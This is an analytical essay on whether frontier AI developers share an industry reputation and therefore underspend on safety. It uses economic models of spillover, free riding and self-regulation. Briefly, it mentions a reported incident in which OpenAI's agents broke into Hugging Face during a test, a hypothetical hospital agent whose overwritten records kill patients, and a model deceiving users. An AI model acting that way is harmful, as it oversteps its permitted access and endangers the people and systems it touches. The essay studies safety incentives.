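# Collective industry reputation and free riding among AI developers

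## What does it mean for AI developers to share a reputation?

An industry's collective reputation is what outsiders believe about its firms as a group and apply to each one because they can't easily tell the firms apart. Scholars have studied such reputations in chemicals, nuclear power, banking and other industries where one firm's accident can cost its competitors money. The companies that build the most capable AI systems may be in the same position. If they are, each has a stake in how carefully the others work. Some people expect this shared risk to push developers to regulate themselves through joint bodies, while others expect each developer to leave the precautions to its rivals and benefit from the trust they earn.

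A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic makes Claude. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Google builds the Gemini models, mostly in its laboratory Google DeepMind. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes Grok. Microsoft and Amazon have their own models and also rent out computing power, which Anthropic and others depend on. Some of these companies work together on safety through a non-profit called the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 the Forum's *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It did not list xAI or any Chinese developer, so more firms could damage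 the industry's reputation than belong to the Forum.

### Individual and collective reputation

A firm's individual reputation is what outsiders expect of it based on its own past conduct, while a collective reputation is based on the past conduct of a group. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, the economist Tirole (1993) gave what he believed to be the first formal account of how the two interact. He took a group's reputation to reflect the average past behaviour of its members, and observed that it matters only when outsiders can see some, but not all, of what each member has done. If they could see nothing, no member would gain anything by behaving well, and if they could see everything, they would judge each member on its own record and ignore the group's. When outsiders catch only some misconduct, a member with a clean visible record may be honest or may have escaped notice, and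 the worse the group's past, the more they suspect the latter.

The group members Tirole described were people, such as officials who might take bribes or workers in a car plant. Management scholars later applied the idea to industries, treating firms as the members. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King's 2008 study of the US chemical industry, used the term "reputation commons" for a reputation that all firms in an industry draw on and any one of them can damage, as one herder can ruin a shared pasture. Such a commons exists only when observers can't judge a firm independently of its rivals.

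Tirole considered two ways of punishing a member who misbehaves. Either the trading partner refuses to deal with him, or the group expels him. A car buyer doesn't know who fitted the brakes, but the manufacturer may know and can fire that worker, so the worker takes care. OpenAI can't fire Meta the way a manufacturer fires a worker, and an industry can't expel a firm unless its firms create that power.

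In *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, Yue and Ingram give three reasons why outsiders judge a firm by its industry. First, firms in the same industry use similar technology and management practices, so people treat a failure at one as a sign of problems at the others. Second, outsiders often lack the knowledge to compare firms or find it too expensive to do so. Third, people remember extreme events, so a single disaster affects their view of the whole industry too much. Only the third reason involves a mistake. If two developers train their models by nearly the same method and one model starts deceiving its users, a well-informed engineer ought to worry about the other model too.

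Customers can be unsure who made a product, and they can also be unsure how good it is. Barnett and King mention an episode in which contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salad products, and a salad shopper may well be unsure of both. Hardly anyone confuses ChatGPT with Claude, but customers can't see which is safer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare AI customers to airline passengers, who cannot inspect the software that flies the plane, and add that even specialists struggle to explain why a neural network produced a given output. So if AI developers share a reputation, they share it because their safety is hard to observe, and credible comparisons of safety could separate their reputations again.

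### Three effects of one firm's failure

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each have contracts with 100 hospitals for an AI agent that orders medicines and updates patients' records. Alder's agent overwrites the allergy records at several hospitals, and patients die. Forty hospitals cancel their contracts with Alder. What happens to Birch and Cedar?

Perhaps the forty hospitals go back to human clerks, and Birch and Cedar keep their 100 contracts each. In that case, only Alder loses business, because hospitals have judged it on its own record.

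Alternatively, the hospitals that use Birch and Cedar ask what would stop the same thing from happening to them, get no answer they can check, and begin switching the agents off. Birch and Cedar fall to 85 contracts each, though neither has done anything wrong. This is called spillover, the loss that one firm's failure causes to other firms that did not fail.

Alternatively, there could be a rival gain, where the forty hospitals still want an agent but choose another developer. They split evenly between Birch and Cedar, which rise to 120 contracts each.

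Birch's interest in Alder's safety depends on which of these outcomes it expects. If Birch expects rival gain, it has no commercial reason to help Alder avoid an accident, and some reason to advertise how much safer its own agent is. If it expects Alder alone to lose, it can be indifferent. Birch stands to gain from spending money or effort to make Alder more careful only if it expects spillover.

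Both effects can occur at once. Suppose that 20 of Birch's hospitals switch off their agents in alarm while 20 of Alder's former customers sign up. Birch still has 100 contracts, so an observer who counts only contracts will conclude that the accident did not affect Birch. The balance can also shift from gain to harm as trouble spreads. Yue and Ingram cite work by Wade, Swaminathan and Saxon on American brewing before national Prohibition, where the trouble was a legal ban rather than an accident. When one state outlawed alcohol, breweries multiplied in neighbouring states, which picked up the trade. But when too many of a state's neighbours had outlawed it, the number of breweries in that state fell, because brewing itself had begun to look illegitimate.

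### Five audiences

Alder's hospitals are one of several audiences, and developers may have separate reputations with one audience but a shared reputation with another. Askell and colleagues partly address this by noting that individuals, companies and public institutions have different amounts of information when they buy AI. At least five audiences matter for AI developers.

Consumers know little about AI developers beyond their brands. They can't test a model for dangerous behaviour, and much of what they believe about safety probably comes from news about AI in general, so one would expect them to be the audience most likely to lump developers together.

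Business customers can run trials, question the supplier, write conditions into the contract and consult published rankings. In November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index that both companies cite. That index ranks capability, so a bank may have a precise view of which model is most capable but only a vague one of which is least likely to do damage. In that case, the developers have individual reputations for performance and a shared one for safety.

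Investors can sell one company's shares and keep another's, and now that Anthropic is publicly traded, its share price can fall on news about Anthropic alone. (Share prices are a less clear signal for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which also have large older businesses.) But investors also care about future regulation, because it affects future profits. Even when they know which developer was at fault, they may value the others less because they expect new rules for everyone.

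In Tirole's account, a group's reputation stops mattering when people have full information about its members. Staff come closest to this because they see their own employer from the inside and hear about other developers from former colleagues. A researcher who loses faith in one developer can join a competitor, which is a form of rival gain, or leave the field, in which case the whole industry loses a researcher.

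Governments often treat an industry as one, even though they can demand information that nobody else gets and so should be good at telling firms apart. Barnett and King explain that a common policy is easier to administer and leaves less room for corruption. Sometimes the government also can't tell who is responsible. The United States charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it could not establish which of them had contributed to the dumps. In AI, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the White House met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December 2026 to discuss the AI accord that all six had signed. The White House announced one set of dates for the whole group, including an external auditor by the end of December and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of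 January 2027. A developer can thus have an excellent individual reputation in Washington and still face the same demands as the firm that caused the alarm. Such common sanctions produce spillover between firms, as shared reputation does, but Barnett and King count them as a separate route to a shared fate.

### The optimistic argument and its rival

Industry self-regulation means rules that firms in an industry set for themselves and apply through a joint body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a new body of this kind in September 2026, a standards organisation without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The argument that a shared reputation will lead developers to regulate themselves, and to mean it, needs four premises:

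1. **Spillover:** a serious failure at one developer costs the other developers customers, investment or freedom from regulation.
2. **Expectation:** developers expect this to happen.
3. **Size:** the loss they expect is large enough to change what they spend on safety and what they demand of each other.
4. **Discipline:** developers can observe each other's conduct and can make a careless one pay for it.

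If all four are true, developers have a motive to write common rules and the means to make them stick.

Companies' warnings to their investors offer some direct evidence for the expectation premise. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate risk disclosures, quotes Microsoft's annual report for 2018, which warned that bad data practices "by Microsoft or others" could impair the acceptance of AI. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale was blunter, warning that a significant safety incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring on a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). These warnings are weak evidence, however, because companies that sell shares in the United States have to disclose the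 risks to their business, and Anthropic's list ran to 93 pages out of 335. The passage shows that Anthropic considers spillover possible, but the size premise needs something more, such as evidence that someone there has estimated the loss or postponed a model because of it.

The argument depends more on the discipline premise than its place at the end of the list suggests. In the hospital example, spillover gives Birch a reason to care about Alder's agent. It gives Birch no new reason to be careful with its own, because an accident at Birch does Birch the same damage whether or not Alder and Cedar suffer too. To make Alder's agent safer, Birch has to be able to see what Alder is doing and do something about it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose work Barnett and King build on, found that people who shared fisheries, forests and groundwater could protect them without an outside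 authority when they were able to negotiate common rules, observe compliance and enforce it. In many industries, antitrust law forbids a central body to control and sanction its members, an obstacle that lobster fishermen mostly don't face. According to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in September 2026 for a narrow waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US antitrust law, declared himself "deeply suspicious" of such requests.

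The rival prediction is that developers will free-ride, benefiting from the trust that other firms earn by their caution without being cautious themselves. The reasoning goes back to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a self-interested member of a group contributes nothing if it gets the benefit either way. A developer that holds back a model for two more months of testing bears all the losses from the delay and may lose the advantage of being first. But the public confidence that its care produces benefits every developer, including any that skipped the tests.

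Both sides of the dispute can start from the same fact. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts the optimists' premise that one careless developer could devastate the entire industry. It infers from this that developers will take too little care, because the market is so competitive that each has a strong incentive to cut corners and let its competitors absorb most of the cost. It also argues that the industry as a whole would earn more if it avoided an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979. The firms may therefore fail to reach a solution even though all of them would be better off with one.

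Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation between developers: they trust each other, they gain a lot if all cooperate, they lose little if they cooperate and others don't, they gain little by cheating, and they lose a lot if everyone cheats. Reputational spillover mainly affects the last condition. A developer may believe that an industry-wide disaster would ruin it but still race ahead if it thinks a rival would use any pause to overtake it. Anthropic seems to have had something like this in mind when it warned investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, a warning that NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* highlights.

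The heads of the companies disagree about this too. Amodei called for common standards, citing the July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI repository Hugging Face during a test, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed his call. According to a summary by Fladgate's lawyers, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. He could be right even without any spillover, provided each developer stands to lose enough from its own accidents. His view relies on individual reputation and makes joint bodies look unnecessary. The next sections test the four premises, beginning with what a firm will spend on safety when its rivals share the damage.

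## Why would a firm underspend on safety when its rivals share the damage?

When an AI developer decides whether to pay for a precaution, it compares the price with the losses it expects to avoid. It leaves out losses that would fall on other developers, so it may turn down a precaution that a single owner of the whole industry would buy.

Let c be the cost of the precaution, d the amount by which it cuts the chance of an accident, and D the loss that an accident brings to the firm that has it. A firm that looks only to its own profits takes care if

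dD > c.

Now suppose that the accident also costs each of the other n − 1 firms a fraction s of D. Each of them gains dsD from the precaution without paying for it. The firms together come out ahead if

dD(1 + (n − 1)s) > c.

The firm skips any precaution whose price lies between dD and dD(1 + (n − 1)s), although the industry would profit from it.

Suppose two more developers, Dogwood and Elm, join Alder, Birch and Cedar from the hospital example, so that n = 5. All the figures here are invented. An accident at Alder would cost Alder $10 billion and each of the other four $4 billion, so s = 0.4. Two more months of testing would cut the chance of that accident by 2 percentage points. The testing is therefore worth $0.2 billion to Alder (2% of $10 billion) and $0.08 billion to each of the others (2% of $4 billion). If it costs $0.3 billion, Alder skips it, even though it is worth $0.52 billion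 to the five developers together.

The other four developers face the same sum when they consider testing their own agents. Alder's results look like this, compared with a world in which nobody tests:

| Who tests | Alder's gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Only Alder | −$0.10 billion |
| All five | +$0.22 billion |
| Everyone except Alder | +$0.32 billion |

Alder is $0.1 billion better off skipping the tests, whatever the others do. Since the same is true of each developer, nobody tests, and each ends up $0.22 billion worse off than if all had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma and a numerical example of Olson's argument about groups.

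### Exposure to rivals and the reward for policing them

As in the hospital example, even the strongest spillover gives Alder no new reason to test its own agent. If s rises to 1, the industry's gain from Alder's testing rises from $0.52 billion to $1 billion, but Alder's own gain stays at $0.2 billion, so it still skips the tests. Alder also becomes more exposed to Birch's accidents, but this doesn't change its decision because it bears their cost whether or not it tests.

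With s back at 0.4, Birch would pay up to $0.08 billion to make Alder test. Alder would need $0.1 billion to agree, the difference between the price of the tests and what they are worth to it. Birch won't pay that much alone, but Birch and Cedar could split the payment and both come out ahead. A fine of more than $0.1 billion for skipping the tests would also work, provided the other firms could find out who had skipped them and collect the money.

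Firms can also free ride on policing. Dogwood gains $0.08 billion if Birch and Cedar pay Alder to test, so it would rather let them pay than contribute. Each firm would likewise prefer that others pay for inspectors and bear the ill feeling that comes from accusing a competitor. But the sums are smaller, and two of the five firms can get Alder to test if they can strike a deal and check that Alder keeps it.

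The result reverses if rivals gain from an accident. Suppose Alder's accident sends customers to the other four developers and earns each of them $1 billion. Testing is still worth $0.2 billion to Alder, but it reduces the others' combined expected profit by $0.08 billion, so the five together gain only $0.12 billion. If the tests cost $0.15 billion, Alder runs them and the industry's total profit falls. Alder then spends more on safety than is best for the industry's profit. These figures count only the developers' gains and losses, so a precaution that lowers the industry's profit may still benefit the public by much more than it costs.

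### When outsiders spread the blame

So far, Alder has borne its full $10 billion loss, and its rivals' losses have been additional. Alder has less reason to be careful if outsiders can't tell which developer was at fault and spread a fixed amount of blame over all of them. Its loss is then D/n, or $2 billion, and the tests are worth only $0.04 billion to Alder, though still $0.2 billion to the five developers together. If the tests cost $0.1 billion, Alder would buy them when it bears the full loss but not when the blame is spread. The shared reputation here weakens a firm's motive to make its own product safe, unlike a spillover that adds to rivals' losses without reducing the firm's own.

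*Collective Reputation and Quality* (Winfree and McCluskey, 2005) models this case for growers of regional foods such as Washington apples. Shoppers can't judge the taste of an apple before they eat it, and they never learn who grew it. All growers therefore get the same price, which depends on the reputation R of the region's fruit. That reputation moves towards the average quality of what the growers sell, at a speed k that reflects how fast shoppers learn. A grower who sells poor apples at the price that earlier good apples earned uses up some of the shared reputation, much as a fishing boat depletes a shared stock of fish. Selling better apples than shoppers expect improves that reputation, but the grower who does so gets only a small part of the return.

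In the long run, on their analysis, the growers settle where

p′(R) = (1 + rN/k) × c′(q).

Here p′ is the rise in price that a little more reputation brings, c′ is the cost of a little more quality, r is the rate at which growers discount the future and N is the number of growers. If r = 5% a year and k = 0.5, a lone grower stops improving its apples when another dollar spent on quality would raise the price by $1.10. Five growers stop when another dollar from each would bring each of them $1.50, and a thousand stop when it would bring each of them $101. As the number of growers rises, they leave a larger number of profitable improvements undone.

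One step in the derivation is doubtful. Winfree and McCluskey assume each grower expects its rivals to match any rise in reputation with an equal rise in quality, because reputation and quality are equal once the market has settled. But that equality doesn't show how rivals respond when the market hasn't settled. If each grower instead treats its rivals' quality as fixed, the multiplier becomes N(1 + r/k), and the five growers stop at $5.50 rather than $1.50. Quality still falls as the number of growers rises, and it falls faster than in their derivation.

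The apple growers' record is consistent with the model. The grading system rewarded colour, shape and size, which shoppers could see, and took little account of taste. A study by Quagrainie, McCluskey and Loureiro, using prices from 1996 to 1999, found that Washington apples had a good but declining reputation. The industry persuaded the state to ban most fresh sales of the previous year's crop after 1 October, because old apples lose their crispness. One packing house sued to keep selling them, and in 2002 a judge ruled in its favour. The lawsuit illustrates how one firm's interest can differ from the group's, but none of this isolates the effect of the number of growers, and shoppers may have lost interest in the apples for other reasons.

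Winfree and McCluskey propose a compulsory minimum standard, set at the quality a lone grower would choose, which leaves every grower better off in their model. They also consider whether growers who keep up their quality could deter cheating by threatening to lower it for a while if the common reputation slips. They doubt that this would work in a large group, and point out that the damage to the reputation would outlast the punishment. Among AI developers, carrying out the threat would mean careful firms deliberately becoming less careful, which is hard to recommend. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, extend the reasoning to imports when buyers know the country of origin but not the maker. They conclude that countries with more exporting firms sell worse goods at lower prices.

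All these results assume that nobody can reward or expel an individual producer. In *The Economics of Collective Brands*, members of a group that monitors perfectly and expels shirkers invest more than they would alone. The next section discusses this possibility.

### When rivals may ruin the industry anyway

In the first example, each accident did separate damage, so Alder's tests were worth $0.2 billion whether Birch was careful or reckless. That changes if a single disaster would destroy the business for everybody, for instance by leading governments to ban AI agents. If Birch has already ruined the market, Alder's profits are no higher for having avoided an accident of its own.

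Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied choices of this kind. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags but may still receive a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. In a computer network, a virus that enters through one unprotected machine can spread to all the others and damage them. The network is the closer parallel to a ruined reputation, because a bomb destroys only one aircraft.

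Suppose that each of Alder's four rivals has a 10% chance of a disaster that would ruin the whole industry. The chance that none of them does so is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Alder's tests pay off only in that case, so their value falls from $0.2 billion to about $0.13 billion. In the model's general form, a firm takes care if

c < pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹,

where L is the loss, p is the risk that the firm can remove by its own care, and q is the risk that comes from each careless rival. As the number of careless rivals grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. With enough of them about, no precaution is worth buying.

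Alder's decision now depends partly on what its rivals do, so the game is no longer always a prisoner's dilemma. Kunreuther and Heal give an example with two airlines in which screening costs 185. It is worth 200 to an airline whose rival also screens and 180 to one whose rival doesn't, so each airline does what it expects the other to do. It is therefore stable for both to screen or for neither to, although each pays 185 if both screen and loses an expected 280 if neither does. Each airline would screen if it were assured that the other would. Such assurance would not have changed Alder's choice in the first example, because Alder did better by skipping the tests even when it was certain that the other four would run theirs.

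The cost of safety tests determines which game the developers are playing. If the tests cost $0.3 billion, Alder skips them however safe its rivals are. If they cost $0.15 billion, Alder would run them if its four rivals were safe, but not if all four were risky. If two of the four were safe, the tests would be worth $0.16 billion to Alder, so it would run them.

One firm's decision to invest in safety can lead others to do the same. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, describe three airlines, none of which screens its bags. The third is much more likely than the others to pass on a bomb. Screening would cost each of the first two 85. It is worth at most 75 to them while the third doesn't screen, but at least 90 once the third does, so both then start screening. A regulator could therefore get all three to screen by pressuring only the third. When a risky firm threatens all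 the others equally, the firms to persuade first are those that put the rest in most danger. For AI, that would be the least careful developer, which is probably also the hardest to persuade.

The $0.13 billion figure assumes that a rival's disaster would destroy everything Alder had left to lose. If it destroyed only 40%, the tests would be worth about $0.17 billion. Alder may also suffer more from its own disaster than from a rival's, because it would face the lawsuits and criminal charges. The argument that care is pointless because another firm will cause a disaster anyway is therefore weaker than it sounds, unless that disaster is very likely and would destroy everything.

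### How a bad reputation outlives the people who earned it

Apple shoppers know nothing about individual growers, but Tirole studied groups whose members' past conduct is partly visible. Honest members never cheat, dishonest members always do, and opportunists cheat when they benefit from it. In each period, a member meets a new trading partner, who offers him one of two jobs. The riskier job is more profitable for both sides if the member is honest, but badly hurts the partner if the member cheats. The safer job brings in less and puts less at risk.

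The partner judges the member by a noisy record of his past behavior. The more often the member has cheated, the more likely the record is to show that he has cheated at least once, but some members who have cheated still have clean records. The partner also doesn't know how long the member has been in the group, and so can't tell how many chances to cheat he has had.

Suppose all opportunists behave. Then everyone with a clean record is safe to deal with, except dishonest members whose cheating hasn't come to light. If there are few enough of those, partners offer the better job to anyone with a clean record, and an opportunist whose cheating is discovered loses that job. Say, again with invented numbers, that the better job pays him 10 more per period than the other, cheating brings in 3, past cheating is discovered half the time, and a payoff next period is worth 0.9 of the same payoff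 today. Cheating earns him 3 now but loses him an average of 5 next period, which is worth 4.5 today, so he behaves.

If all opportunists cheat, many people with clean records are cheats who haven't been found out, so partners offer everyone the lesser job. An opportunist who behaved would get no better work than one who cheated, so he cheats, and the partners are right not to trust him.

The same group, with the same people and payoffs, can settle into either trust or distrust. Trust requires records good enough that cheats fear exposure, while distrust requires records poor enough that a clean one is only weak evidence of honesty.

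Tirole then supposes that the trusting state suffers one bad period, in which the gain from cheating rises sharply and every opportunist cheats. The gain then falls back to 3. In the simplest version of his model, a second offence adds nothing to the chance of exposure, so an opportunist who has cheated once goes on cheating. This explains the next few periods, but not why newcomers fail to restore the group's good name as they replace retiring members.

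New members arrive with clean records, but partners can't tell them from older members whose cheating hasn't come out. Suppose that partners would need eleven periods to regain their trust even if every newcomer behaved. An opportunist who cheats throughout that time collects 3 per period, worth 20.6 on the day he arrives. Behaving would protect his chance of the better job only from the twelfth period on, which is worth at most 15.7, so he cheats. The next newcomers join a group that cheats no less than before, and they make the same choice. Long after the original culprits have gone, members still suffer from what Tirole called an "original sin of their elders".

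Rebuilding the group's reputation would take more than one period without cheating. A one-period crackdown would shorten the wait from eleven periods to ten. Cheating would then be worth 19.5 to a newcomer and behaving at most 17.4, so cheating would resume when the crackdown ended. The crackdown would have to last until the remaining wait was short enough for newcomers to gain more by behaving than by cheating.

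A group can also escape a bad reputation by replacing its members. In Tirole's application to companies, a firm that lost its reputation for quality under lax managers may recover only if it can afford to dismiss its whole workforce, because it can't tell which workers are honest.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Required Reading #6* (2008) includes a question about the effect of an amnesty in the paper's model. By the model's logic, an amnesty could help because it would give opportunists a clean record to protect again. But it would also clear the records of incorrigible cheats, and partners might refuse to trust anyone until the cheats had offended again and been caught.

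Levin (2009), in *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, found a similar asymmetry when he let conditions vary at random. A group with a strong reputation can keep it as conditions worsen, while a group with a poor one may not recover when conditions improve.

For an AI developer, the equivalent of cheating would be skipping safety tests and letting customers assume it had run them. In Tirole's model, the public's opinion of AI affects what the tests are worth, which it did not in Alder's original calculation. If customers distrust every developer regardless of its record, a good record earns nothing, and developers that would have taken care to protect theirs no longer have a reason to.

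### A handful of famous firms

Washington has too many apple growers for shoppers to know them by name, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and journalists and regulators follow all of them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could not stay anonymous. A developer whose model causes a large accident should expect to bear most of the loss itself, even if some damage also falls on its rivals. Free riding is therefore probably a milder problem among AI developers than among apple growers.

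Some harms can't easily be traced to one developer. If a fraudster clones someone's voice, the victim may have no idea which company's system produced it. A hospital may buy an agent from a supplier that built it on another company's model, and patients may blame AI without learning the name of either company. When developers publish models that anyone can download and modify, it can be hard to settle who was at fault. Blame for such harms may spread across the industry, leaving the developer that could have prevented them with little to gain by doing so.

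Even when outsiders can trace an accident to its source, they can't easily see how much care the developer took beforehand. A careless developer that has been lucky looks much like a careful one and earns the same trust until it has an accident. The apple example is a closer comparison here. Published rankings of AI models compare capability, as the apple graders compared colour and size, and a developer that spends more on a quality outsiders can't see gains little from it until something goes wrong at a competitor.

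The small number of developers also matters less if outsiders learn slowly. Winfree and McCluskey's formula divides the number of firms, N, by the speed of learning, k. Shoppers learn about apples every time they eat one, but serious AI accidents may be years apart, and a long quiet period reveals little about who has been careful. If k falls from 0.5 to 0.05 in the earlier illustration, five firms stop improving when another dollar from each would bring each $6 instead of $1.50. At that speed a lone firm would stop at $2, so slow learning would cause part of the shortfall even with only one firm.

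Tirole's assumption that individual records are partly visible fits AI better than the assumption that buyers know nothing about individual producers, but his explanation of why a bad reputation persists fits less well. It depends on partners being unable to tell new members from established ones, and anyone can find out when an AI company was founded. His model also assumes that members are too small to change the group's reputation by themselves, whereas one AI developer out of five can shift the average. A customer who signs a contract for several years also has more chance to learn about a developer than Tirole's partners, who meet each member only once. His model is therefore weak grounds for predicting that one scandal would leave AI developers in permanent disrepute.

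The interdependent-security model applies most directly to the worst cases, in which a disaster at one developer would close the market for all. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could require its members to screen every bag, with each member refusing transfers from airlines that didn't comply. An airline can protect itself this way because the danger arrives in transferred bags. AI developers have no similar way to protect their reputations. Alder can refuse to connect its agents to Birch's, but it can't stop hospitals from hearing about an accident at Birch and wondering whether Alder's systems are safe.

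## When does a shared reputation make firms more careful?

Sharing a reputation made the apple growers less careful, but it can also make firms more careful. A small firm may be too little known to gain much from a good record, a firm with an excellent record may rely on it and make less effort, and a firm with a terrible record may stop trying. Economists have built models in which a shared name reduces each of these problems. The models depend on conditions that the apple growers did not meet well, and AI developers may not meet them much better.

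### A name that customers know

In *Collective Brands*, Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2015) ask why customers pay extra for labels such as Champagne and Parma ham when any producer could sell poor goods under them. They argue that customers rarely see enough of one small producer's goods to judge their quality, so the producer earns little by making them well. A shared label covers more of the market, so customers learn more about it, and a good record raises prices more than it would for one small producer.

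An earlier draft, *The Economics of Collective Brands*, includes a worked example. A quarter of firms are able to improve their products by investing. An able firm that invests makes a good product 95% of the time, and all other firms make one 40% of the time. Able firms can recognise each other and form groups, but customers can't tell which firms are able. Customers see only how a firm's or group's first products turned out, and decide what to pay for the next ones. Investing costs 0.14, on a scale where a good product is worth 1 to a customer. A lone firm would earn only 0.12 from investing, so it doesn't invest. Each member of a group of three would earn 0.19, so all three invest.

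The extra gain comes from what customers infer. They put the chance that a lone firm is able at 44% if its product is good and 3% if it is bad. For a group of three, they put the chance that its members are able at 82% if all three products are good, but only 14% if one is bad. A member of the group therefore loses more from a failure than a lone firm would. As the group grows beyond three, one failure matters less. Customers who see four good products out of five still put the chance at 47%, and some other member's product is also more likely to have failed anyway. In this example, groups of up to five invest, but a group of six doesn't.

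The limit on size disappears if the group can detect and expel members that don't invest. Each new member then gives customers more evidence about the label, and every member gains more from investing. A group that can't monitor its members can grow without weakening their incentive to invest only if firms that invest never make a bad product. Customers can then tell from a single bad product that a member didn't invest, which discredits the whole group.

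Fishman and colleagues cite evidence of both the benefit of a shared name and the free riding. Castriota and Delmastro found that an Italian wine brand's reputation rises with the number of bottles it sells and falls with the number of producers who share it. Jin and Leslie found that chain restaurants are cleaner than independent ones, but that franchisees' restaurants are less clean than those the chain runs itself. Champagne is harder to explain. Fishman and colleagues speculate that its natural boundaries happen to enclose about the right number of producers, but Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago (2024), in *Collective Quality*, count more than 16,000 growers and 300 Champagne houses, so the label probably relies on monitoring.

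Frontier developers are already too well known to need a common label. Fishman and colleagues' argument applies better to rare disasters, where five developers' clean records provide more evidence about the risk than one developer's, but only about the risk that comes from what the five have in common. In the model, group members are alike because they chose each other, but nobody chose which companies would count as the AI industry.

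### A reputation that can't get too good

*The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2016) studies firms that have to keep investing. Customers remember the last two products sold under a name. Only the competent firms can improve their chances by investing.

Suppose first that making a good product takes rare know-how, as watchmaking does, so only a competent firm that invests can do it. Suppose also that 80% of firms are competent and that their investments succeed 90% of the time. A firm selling under its own name proves its competence with one good product. It can then charge 0.90 next time even if its latest product is bad, so it can skip an investment without an immediate loss.

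When two such firms share a name, one good product shows customers that at least one of the firms is competent, but they may be buying from the other. They will pay 0.85 if the next product is also good and only 0.64 if it is bad. Customers never pay as much for the shared name as for the best individual name, so the firms can't rely on it and stop making an effort.

Sharing a reputation can also weaken the incentive to invest. Customers eventually forget the earlier success, and a firm that has skipped an investment can hope that its partner's good products will cover for it. Sharing therefore helps only if firms don't care too much about later profits. Neeman and colleagues prove their result for firms that start with a high reputation and value the next period's profit at no more than a third of the current period's. A firm that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's would meet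 that limit only if its investment decisions were more than ten years apart.

Another case is products for which quality control matters most. A competent firm that invests never fails, so a single bad product convinces customers that the firm is incompetent. If the firm sells under its own name, a good product next time won't change their minds, so it may stop investing. If it shares a reputation with another firm, customers may blame the partner for the failure, so the firm can still gain by doing better. In this case, sharing a reputation helps when customers start with a low opinion of the firms.

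AI safety resembles quality control more than watchmaking, because one disaster reveals more than a year without one. But even in the quality-control case, a shared reputation makes firms more careful only if the next period's profit is worth less than half of the current one's. For the same firm, that means decisions more than six years apart. AI developers decide how much to test more often than that, each time they release a model. They are also well known, so they could not easily pass a failure off as a rival's.

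### When free riders make others work harder

Fleckinger and colleagues reach the more surprising result that free riding by some members makes others more careful. In one example, producers' costs of making a good product are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Customers value a good product at 1 and a bad one at 0. Experts recognise two-thirds of the good products, which then sell for 1. All other products sell at prices based on the reputation of whoever made them.

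A producer with its own reputation and a cost of 0.2 makes good products 87.5% of the time. If customers were sure that it always made good products, they would pay 1 even for the ones that experts had missed, so it would gain nothing by making good products.

If all producers share a reputation, those with high costs make bad products and lower the price of unrecognised goods to 0.25. This makes expert recognition worth 0.75 to a producer. Every producer with a cost below 0.5, including the one with a cost of 0.2, then always makes good products, and the others never do. Half of all products are good, compared with 45% when each producer has its own reputation.

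But the producers who do the work have a reason to leave. The one with a cost of 0.2 earns 0.55 in the group and would earn 0.70 alone. Once it leaves, the producer with the next-lowest cost has the same reason to follow, and the group dissolves. Fleckinger and colleagues propose a club that charges each member a fee of 1 and pays the member a bonus of 1.5 whenever experts recognise its product. Every member then makes good products, the fees exactly cover the bonuses, and nobody wants to leave. The club doesn't need to know its members' costs, only the prices they receive.

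All of this assumes that good news gets out and bad news doesn't. When only bad news gets out, as in scandals over contaminated milk or car emissions, a firm takes care in order to keep a reputation it could lose. Free riders lower that reputation and so weaken everyone's motive. If outsiders detect two-thirds of bad products, half of the products are good under a shared reputation, while separate reputations can support two-thirds. (Separate reputations can also fail completely, because a firm that customers expect to be careless has no good name to protect.)

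News about AI safety is mostly about failures, so the encouraging version of the model probably doesn't apply. A club that pays bonuses also stops working, because it has no good news to reward. A club could instead fine members for bad products, but the less often outsiders catch bad products, the larger the fine must be. In the model, the fine is half the price of a good product when outsiders catch two-thirds of the bad ones, and nine times the price when they catch a tenth. Even a small chance of recognising good work would make bonuses possible again, and for AI, an independent audit whose results customers trust could provide that chance.

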